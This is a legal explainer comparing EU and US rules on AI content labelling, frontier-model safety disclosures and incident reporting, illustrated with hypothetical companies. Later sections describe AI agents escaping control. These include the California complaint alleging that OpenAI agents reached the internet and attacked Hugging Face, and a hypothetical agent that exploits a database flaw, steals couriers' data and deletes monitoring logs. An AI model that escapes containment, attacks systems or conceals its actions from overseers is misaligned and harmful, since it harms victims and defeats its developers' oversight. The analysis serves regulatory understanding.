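Emotion recognition infers feelings from a face or voice, and biometric categorisation sorts people into groups by physical features. The Act defines a deepfake broadly, as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI-made video of a real street can be a deepfake even if everyone in it is invented.

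The exception for text requires both human review and editorial responsibility. A news site that publishes AI-written election reports without checking them must label them. If an editor checks the reports and the publisher takes responsibility for them, the site doesn't have to label them, so readers may not learn that software wrote them.

A notice or label doesn't make a banned practice lawful. The Act prohibits most emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Omnibus added a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

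Firms can also be wrong about who has a duty. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), another law firm's alert, lists machine-readable marking as a task for both providers and deployers, but Article 50(2) binds only providers.

Providers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, so a video that such a system produced in October may lawfully lack a hidden mark. If the video was a deepfake, the firm that used the system to make it already had to label it. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) confirms FEDIL's reading that Article 50 covers systems of any age but not content already available before 2 August 2026.

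### The guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission's guidelines define terms such as "deepfake" and give examples of what falls under each exception. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved the final wording on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready. The guidelines apply only once formally adopted.

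The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describes them as adopted. But on 5 November it offered them in only 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, without Romanian, so they may not yet have been formally adopted. This makes little difference, because Article 50 applies directly and guidelines do not bind the courts.

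Independent experts drafted the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), and the European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

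A firm that signs the code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. A firm that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and it may face more questions from the authorities. The code covers only marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes and text, so firms choose for themselves how to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot or that emotion recognition is in use.

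The code normally requires two layers of hidden marking. The provider records in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the content) that AI made or altered the content, and signs this record digitally so that later tampering can be detected. It also adds a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people cannot perceive. Metadata is easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot, but a watermark should survive screenshots, cropping, compression and being photographed or filmed from a screen.

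Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may limit the part of their detection tool that checks for them to experts such as fact-checkers and researchers.

Signatories must offer a free tool so that people can detect their marks, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who check large volumes of content. Each tool recognises its own provider's marks, so someone with a suspicious video might have to try dozens of tools. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their tools work together, for example through a public signal in the content that points to the right detector.

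The code requires visible labels to show the capital letters "AI", in a free EU icon or an equivalent design. On a deepfake video, the label must appear at the start, again after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. A spoken notice alone is not enough.

### One advertisement in three places

Suppose an Italian bicycle company makes a 30-second advertisement in January 2027 with a video generator that has five million monthly users. It shows a courier crossing Bologna's Piazza Maggiore on one of the company's bikes. The courier is fictional, but the square is real and the video looks like real footage. The company shows the advertisement in the EU, California and China.

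| | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | California: AI Transparency Act | China: labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Generator's provider, when the system makes the video | Generator's provider, when the system makes the video | Generator's provider, when the system makes the video |
| What the mark must convey | That AI made or altered the video | Provider, system and version, date and time, unique identifier | That AI made the video, provider's name or code, content number |
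| Visible label | Bicycle company, by the viewer's first exposure | Company's choice; the provider must offer it | Provider by default; the company must declare AI content when posting |
| Video platform | No duty under Article 50 for distributing the video | Must show and preserve origin data | Must check the metadata and add its own notice |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for hidden marks from older generators | 2 August 2026; platform duties from 1 January 2027 | 1 September 2025 |

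In the EU, the provider of the generator must add the hidden mark, and the bicycle company, as deployer, must label the deepfake. The company could argue that its advertisement is a creative work, but the exception covers only work that is evidently creative or fictional, and an advertisement designed to pass as real footage would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the company would still have to disclose the deepfake, though with more freedom over where to put the label. If the advertisement showed a cartoon fox riding the bike through an imaginary city, the company would need no label, but the provider would still have to add the hidden mark.

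The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2024), amended in 2025, applies to providers whose generators are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, so it puts no labelling duty on the bicycle company. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A bill introduced in February 2026 would have removed the user threshold, according to BillTrack50 (2026), so smaller providers should check the current text.

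Because the advertisement appears in 2027, large platforms in California must also let viewers inspect its origin data and must not knowingly remove that data. A Californian who sees the video may therefore have to look for this information to learn that AI made it.

China has the strictest rules on visible labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other state bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard. Services that generate video must put a visible label on the opening frame and near the player. The standard requires the label to stay up for at least two seconds, with text whose height is at least 5% of the frame's shorter side. A provider can supply an unlabelled copy if a user asks for one, but the contract must first make clear that the user has a duty to label the content, and the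 provider must then keep records for at least six months.

Platforms in China have to check each upload. If the metadata shows that AI made the video, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the video, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI content. The bicycle company's video, made with a foreign generator, could get the weaker "possibly" label even though the company told the platform the truth.

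### Can one technical solution satisfy all three?

A single set of hidden marks can largely satisfy both the EU and California's AI Transparency Act (CAITA). The chairs of the group that wrote the EU marking code call it "aligned with CAITA's provisions", according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). California requires the mark to record the company, the system and the time, while the EU code only encourages this, so a provider that meets California's requirements goes beyond the EU minimum.

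The likely common format is C2PA, an open industry standard for signed information about a file's origin. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, reads the code's passage on richer origin data as referring to C2PA. Google supports C2PA and is working with OpenAI, Nvidia and others on its own watermark, SynthID (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Both layers of the EU code therefore have candidates that several large companies share.

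China's standard requires its own metadata field, which a C2PA record does not replace. A file can hold both if the generator writes the Chinese field before adding the C2PA signature, because the signature exposes later changes. However, Chinese platforms must add their own details to the metadata when they distribute a video. If someone downloads the advertisement from a Chinese platform and posts it in Italy, the signature may no longer verify, and anyone checking the video would have to rely on the watermark.

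One visible label could also work everywhere. The company could place "AI" in the top right corner with the word "generated" in English and Chinese, large enough for the Chinese standard, and keep it there throughout.

A video generator cannot use the same default setting in all three markets. In China, it must label the video unless the user asks for no label and accepts the conditions. California requires it to give users the option of a label, and labelling every video would remove that choice. In the EU, whether the video needs a label depends on whether it is a deepfake, which the company that publishes it must judge. The same technology can carry the information in all three markets, but the rules differ on who must make it visible.

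### Notices on online platforms

When the advertisement runs on a social network in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires further notices. The network must show that the video is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it. It must also let viewers find out, directly from the advertisement, the main criteria used to select them and, where possible, how to change those criteria. The largest platforms must keep a public archive of the advertisements they show.

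Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems (the software that decides which posts people see) and any options for changing them. The duty covers all online platforms except small businesses, though Pop and Debiasi, in *The Right to Information Evolved*, at one point describe it as a duty of the very largest platforms. They point out that it applies to software that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover, because the order of posts in a feed rarely has a legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

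If the network removes the advertisement because it lacks an AI label, Article 17 requires the network to send the bicycle company a statement of reasons. This is an explanation duty, owed to whoever posted the restricted content. The statement must cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. Platforms must also publish moderation reports, for which the Commission has set standard templates.

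The DSA's notice on targeting overlaps with the GDPR. Pop and Debiasi observe that a network that poorly explains how it used someone's data to select an advertisement for them may breach both laws, which different authorities enforce. They suggest that data protection authorities could sometimes handle such cases, and cite a Court of Justice ruling against Meta that allowed a competition authority to consider GDPR breaches in its own investigation. But data protection authorities have no mandate to enforce the many DSA duties that involve no personal data.

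### When more notices leave people no wiser

Akkanat-Öztürk argues in *Beyond Disclosure* that the DSA risks creating a "transparency paradox", in which platforms disclose more but users understand no more than before, or feel falsely reassured. The paper cites a survey by Turkey's competition authority. Nearly half of the users who read privacy notices did not understand them because of their length or complexity, 71.5% did not know they were sharing personal data on online platforms, and about 80% never changed their privacy settings after first choosing them.

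The survey is evidence that people can receive a great deal of information without becoming better informed. It covered privacy notices in Turkey, however, so it cannot show that DSA notices have failed. Akkanat-Öztürk recommends short notices in context, with further detail for those who want it, and tests on real users.

According to Bontcheva and colleagues, people in tests across several member states noticed every design of the EU's AI icon, but versions with a plain word such as "modified" were significantly clearer. The tests compared icons, so they don't show how well the label works on a crowded phone screen.

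A viewer of the bicycle advertisement may see an AI label, an advertising label and the sponsor's name at once, but have to tap to see the targeting criteria and search the network's terms for the ranking rules. The network could simplify this by keeping the two labels and the sponsor's name on screen and putting everything else, including the video's origin data, behind a single button. Neither the AI Act nor the DSA prevents that.

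## Publishing safety information about a frontier model

Labels on AI-generated videos don't show whether the developer checked what else the model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois require the company that trained the model to disclose that information. Under the EU Act, most of it goes to authorities and to firms that build on the model, while the three states require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model.

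### The EU rules

Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to document the model's design, training and testing. The provider must give this documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also give firms that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The only document the article requires it to publish is a summary of the model's training content.

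Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

These articles are short, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form that shows who may see each piece of information. For example, firms building on a model may see its maximum input size, but only authorities may see how much energy its training used.

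The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The provider must send the AI Office a safety framework, which sets out how it will identify and reduce the risks, and a report on each model. It publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive details.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

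SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report has seven items, including the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

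Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

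New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment introduced the revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

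The bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) also contains duties that California's law lacks. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them only to describe how they approach it. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

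Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Act's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party.

| | EU: Articles 53 and 55, with the code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
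| Threshold | Any general-purpose model; more duties above 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| Published | Summary of training content; summaries of safety framework and model report where necessary | Report on each model; framework from large developers | As in California | As in California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; redacted audit report |
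| Sent only to authorities | Technical documentation, on request; full safety framework and model report | Large developers' summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus the statement of owners and contacts | As in New York |
| Sent to business customers | The model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Updates | Documentation kept current; framework reviewed yearly; reports on the most capable models at least every six months | Framework reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days; internal-use summaries normally every three months | As in California; statement renewed every two years | As in California; statement and audit every year |
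| What developers may withhold | Trade secrets from customers; sensitive commercial and security details from the public | Trade secrets and details that would harm security or public safety, with a reason | As in California | As in California |
| Outside audit | No compliance audit; outside evaluators normally test models with systemic risk | None | None | Yearly compliance audit of large developers |
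| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Start | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models; fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

All four regimes also require incident reports, but the deadlines differ. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that, for some duties, the three states will accept compliance with a federal standard that their own officials recognise as equivalent.

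The penalties in the table for California, New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish the seven-item report, but none of the three laws sets a civil penalty if it doesn't.

### Two developers at the thresholds

Suppose two companies each release a model in the EU and the three states in March 2028, when all the rules in the table apply. Both have signed the EU code.

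Brenta, in Padua, makes the model behind the delivery platform's help chatbot. It used 3 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and 1 × 10^25 for later fine-tuning. The total, 4 × 10^25, is four times the EU threshold but 40% of the American one, so Brenta is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the state laws. Its revenue of $700 million last year does not change this, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

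Redfern, in Oakland, used 8 × 10^25 operations for its main training run and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. The main run alone was below the American threshold, but the state laws also count later training. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 makes Redfern a frontier developer, and its revenue of $2 billion makes it a large frontier developer.

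| Document | Who receives it | Brenta | Redfern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of systemic risk | European Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes | Yes |
| Information for firms building on the model | Those firms | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Public | Yes | Yes |
| EU safety framework | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary | Yes | Yes |
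| EU model report | AI Office; summary for the public where necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI framework | Public | No | Yes, for three states |
| Transparency report with risk summaries | Public | No | Yes, for three states |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | One agency in each state | No | Yes, for three states |
| Statement of owners and contacts | New York and Illinois agencies | No | Yes, for two states |
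| Audit report | Public and Illinois authorities, with redactions | No | Yes, for Illinois |

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. If Brenta started such a run for its next model, its revenue would make it a large frontier developer from that day, so it would need a public framework before it finished the model.

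One framework written to New York's standard of detail should satisfy all three state laws that apply to Redfern, because they list the same ten topics in nearly the same words. These topics include how the developer sets danger thresholds, secures its models and responds to incidents.

Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Redfern can write its published documents once, which supports Davis Wright Tremaine's description. But its other duties are a patchwork, because it has to report to three agencies on different schedules, pay for an audit that only Illinois requires and put its Illinois risk summaries in machine-readable form.

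The start date of Illinois's duty to publish transparency reports is also unclear. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a start date of 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit but no separate date for the reports. The safer reading is that developers must publish the reports from 1 January 2027. A developer that already publishes them for California would have little extra to do.

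Redfern could also base its EU framework on its American one, with additions. The EU code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. The American definition of catastrophic risk roughly matches the first three. It doesn't cover a model that is very good at manipulating people, unless the manipulation leads to an incident of a kind and size included in the definition.

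### Public promises and confidential files

The EU rules largely follow product safety law, with files for authorities and instructions for business customers. The American laws require a developer to publish its own safety rules and penalise it for breaking them.

Part of Redfern's American framework might read as follows:

> We treat a model as dangerous if it can break into a simulated company network without human help. We test for this before release and every three months while our own staff use the model. We will not release a model that can do this until an outside team has tried for two weeks to get past its safeguards and failed.

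If Redfern cuts the outside test to one week without changing its framework, it breaches all three state laws, even if nobody is harmed. A competitor that promises only to "apply appropriate safeguards" has much less to breach. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which New York's "in detail" requirement partly counters. Redfern could also change its framework to promise a one-week test, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change.

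The EU code also lets developers write their own frameworks, but signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for more information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it. The three state laws don't give any agency comparable powers, although a state attorney general can demand documents in an investigation.

The EU approach depends on the AI Office having the time and skill to read what it receives. Söderlund sees this as a general weakness of relying on authorities. Outsiders can check very little. A journalist in Padua can read Brenta's summary of training content and any safety summaries it publishes, but cannot compare them with the full files. A journalist in Chicago can compare Redfern's conduct with its framework. If they don't match, she can report it, and the attorney general may have a case. She can't sue, because only the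 attorney general can enforce the publication duties in each of the three states.

Business customers have stronger rights to information in the EU. The delivery platform sells its couriers a service built on Brenta's model, so Brenta must tell the platform what the model can do and where it fails. Under the code, Brenta normally has to answer a request for further information within 14 days. If Brenta says that the model is unreliable in Romanian, the platform can have a person answer its Romanian-speaking couriers. The three state laws give no such right to a platform in Chicago that uses Redfern's model. It can find the supported languages and intended uses in the public report, but has to negotiate with Redfern for anything else.

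The fines also differ in size. Redfern's maximum fine in the EU would be 3% of its $2 billion revenue, or $60 million. In California, a single violation could cost it $1 million, or 0.05% of revenue, though fines for several violations would add up.

### What the Illinois audit checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification, because the other regimes generally rely on what developers report about themselves. This understates the requirements of the EU code, which normally requires independent evaluators to test a model with systemic risk. The code allows an exception if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

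The EU evaluators examine whether the model is dangerous, while the Illinois auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law and its own framework. If Redfern set its danger threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, an auditor could still find that Redfern had followed its framework perfectly.

The auditor can still catch things that the public cannot, because it is entitled to see the unredacted versions of everything Redfern publishes. It could discover, for example, that the outside test reported as lasting two weeks lasted one. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Redfern cannot make the fee depend on the result. But Redfern chooses and pays the auditor, and can forbid it to take notes and require it to read documents on Redfern's premises. Redfern then has 30 days to publish a summary and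 a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state agency and the attorney general are entitled only to the redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than they do.

Other states considered stronger rules and dropped them. New York removed an audit duty from its bill before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened California's SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering the period to June 2026, concludes that the most ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Illinois is a partial exception, because no other state had required an audit of this kind.

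### How developers have complied

A published framework is weak evidence that SB 53 has changed anything, because California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. It passed the law because their reporting was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. Whether developers follow their frameworks is a better test of compliance, but outsiders can rarely see that.

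From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report on safety incidents every year, and the state's attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Both reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies had them. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

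The most detailed study of how to carry out California's SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies say. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy, because AI changes too quickly for legislators to know yet which rules will work.

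Singer and colleagues say that California still needs to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want it to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. These recommendations suggest that verification is less developed than disclosure. The statute supports this reading, because it requires no audit and gives no agency the right to test a model. The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

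Whistleblowers may provide better evidence of compliance than the published documents. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken SB 53, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar rules. New York's act has no such rules, although the state's general employment law protects some whistleblowers.

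California's main enforcement action so far concerns OpenAI. In August 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

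The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July 2026 and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control, yet missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on these allegations.

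The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, which seems relevant because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. However, SB 53's only sanction for such a statement is a penalty of up to $1 million, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The older laws also let a court order a company to change its conduct, which the state is asking for here.

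A breach of SB 53 could support a claim under the unfair competition law, because that law covers any unlawful business practice and SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws intact. The attorney general might therefore be able to act against a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its seven-item report, although SB 53 itself sets no penalty for such a developer.

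## Reporting one incident to several authorities

A frontier developer like Redfern can plan its framework and model reports months ahead, but it has to write an incident report while its engineers are still working out what happened. Such incidents have already happened. Singer and colleagues note that AI models have gained unauthorised access to external databases.

Suppose that in May 2028 Redfern is testing an AI agent's network-security skills on simulated machines. The agent runs on the model that Redfern released in March. Early on Tuesday 9 May it finds a way onto the internet and breaks into the Italian delivery platform's database through an unknown flaw in the database software. It copies the records of 40,000 couriers, including bank details and scans of identity documents. Three companies learn parts of this at different times (all times Italian):

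- **9 May, 09:00:** The platform's security staff find that an intruder has copied the records.
- **10 May, 15:00:** The platform sends the maker of the database software proof of the flaw.
- **11 May, 17:00:** The platform traces the intruder to Redfern's servers and calls Redfern, which confirms that its agent was responsible.
- **15 May, 14:00:** Redfern's engineers discover that the agent deleted entries from the log they use to monitor it.

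The table lists the reports in the order they are due. A CSIRT is a national team that responds to computer security incidents, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Due | Law | From and to | Time limit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 10 May, 09:00 | NIS2, early warning | Platform to Italy's CSIRT | 24 hours from awareness | Whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act; possible effects in other countries |
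| Thu 11 May, 15:00 | Cyber Resilience Act, early warning | Software maker to its national CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours from awareness | The exploited flaw; EU countries where the product is available |
| Fri 12 May, 09:00 | GDPR | Platform to the data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers of people and records, contact, likely consequences, response |
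| Fri 12 May, 09:00 | NIS2, notification | Platform to Italy's CSIRT | 72 hours from awareness | First assessment of severity and impact; technical traces of the intrusion |
| Sat 13 May, 15:00 | Cyber Resilience Act, notification | Software maker to the same two bodies | 72 hours from awareness | Nature of the flaw and the attack; fixes; what users can do |
| Tue 16 May | AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Redfern to the AI Office | 5 days from learning of the model's involvement | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model involved, response |
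| Thu 18 May, 14:00 | RAISE Act and Illinois law | Redfern to New York's Department of Financial Services, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it arose from internal use |
| Tue 30 May | SB 53 | Redfern to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | As in New York |

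The platform must then send the CSIRT a final report, including the root cause, within a month of its NIS2 notification. The software maker must send one within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

### The platform and the software maker

The NIS2 Directive is the EU's cybersecurity law for important services. It covers larger online marketplaces, including platforms where customers buy meals from restaurants. ENISA describes an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Article 23 requires a report only if the incident is significant, meaning that it has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption or financial loss for the firm, or considerable damage to others. Stolen identity documents could cause that kind of damage.

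The GDPR applies to any security breach that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. Under Article 33, set out in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the controller must notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A cloud company hosting the platform's database would have to tell the platform about the breach without undue delay.

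If the risk is high, the platform must also tell the couriers without undue delay. Article 34, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*, allows a public announcement instead if individual messages would take disproportionate effort. The platform can hardly use that exception, because it has every courier's contact details.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, has required manufacturers to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and any flaw that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. The software maker's early warning is due two hours before Redfern admits responsibility. At that point the break-in still looks like an ordinary attack, so the maker should report it as one. After the admission, the maker could argue that no malicious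 actor was involved, because no criminal was directing Redfern's agent.

### Redfern

Article 55 of the AI Act requires Redfern to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't mention break-ins, but the theft of personal data could count as a breach of such a duty.

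The code of practice, which Redfern has signed, is more specific. It allows two days to report disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a cyberattack, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. Redfern must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. They have fifteen days, ten if someone has died, and two for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Redfern's test agent is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not apply. If the agent had also altered delivery records, and the platform's fraud software had wrongly closed accounts as a result, another company, the software's provider,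 might have to report. This assumes the software was new enough to come under the high-risk rules.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
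4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois bill use the same definition. Redfern's agent injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so whether Redfern must report to the states depends on the deleted log entries. The test measured network skills, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't apply.

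Reporting is the safer choice, although Redfern could still argue that stealing one company's data does not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. All three laws list evading the developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and this agent escaped and then hid the evidence.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day deadline, but the periods also start at different points. New York's can start when Redfern determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* uses only the reasonable-belief test. California counts from discovery and does not say how certain the developer must be. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer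 to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Where the definitions diverge

Small changes to the facts would change which reports are required. If the agent had left the log alone, Redfern would not have to report to the three states, although the same 40,000 people would have lost their data. If it had used a stolen password, the software maker would have no exploited flaw to report. If the database had held only menus and prices, the GDPR would not apply.

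California's law defines "critical safety incident" twice. The theft of model weights counts under the whistleblower rules even if it only damages property, but counts under the reporting rules only if it causes death or bodily injury. The whistleblower definition helps determine which employees the law protects, so they may include people who manage the risk of incidents that the developer would not have to report.

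None of the seven laws expressly requires Redfern to tell the platform. The GDPR's duty to warn the controller applies only to companies that process data on the controller's behalf, and Redfern's reports go to authorities. In this case the platform found the intrusion itself. If Redfern had discovered it first, the couriers might have had to wait for an authority to pass on the warning.

### What stays confidential

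The three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the GDPR can require the platform to tell every affected courier about the same break-in. Some of the facts in Redfern's reports will therefore become public through other companies.

| Fact | When Redfern learned it | Redfern's reports that need it | Who else may hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent escaped and copied couriers' records | 11 May | AI Office and all three states | The couriers, from the platform |
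| The agent used an unknown flaw in the database software | 11 May | AI Office | Users of the software, from its maker |
| The agent deleted log entries | 15 May | AI Office and all three states | Nobody has a right to be told |

Redfern should also check its public statements against these reports. If it tells journalists that it monitored the agent throughout, it will contradict its confidential report to New York. That could breach the bans on misleading safety statements in New York, Illinois and California. The authorities can also compare reports. In California, for example, the Office of Emergency Services may pass an incident report to other state agencies or the federal government.

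### How to prepare the reports

Each company can manage its reports in three steps.

1. **Keep one master record.** The company should start it at the first suspicion and enter each fact with the time someone learned it, because every deadline depends on such a time. The record also keeps different teams from giving different authorities different numbers.
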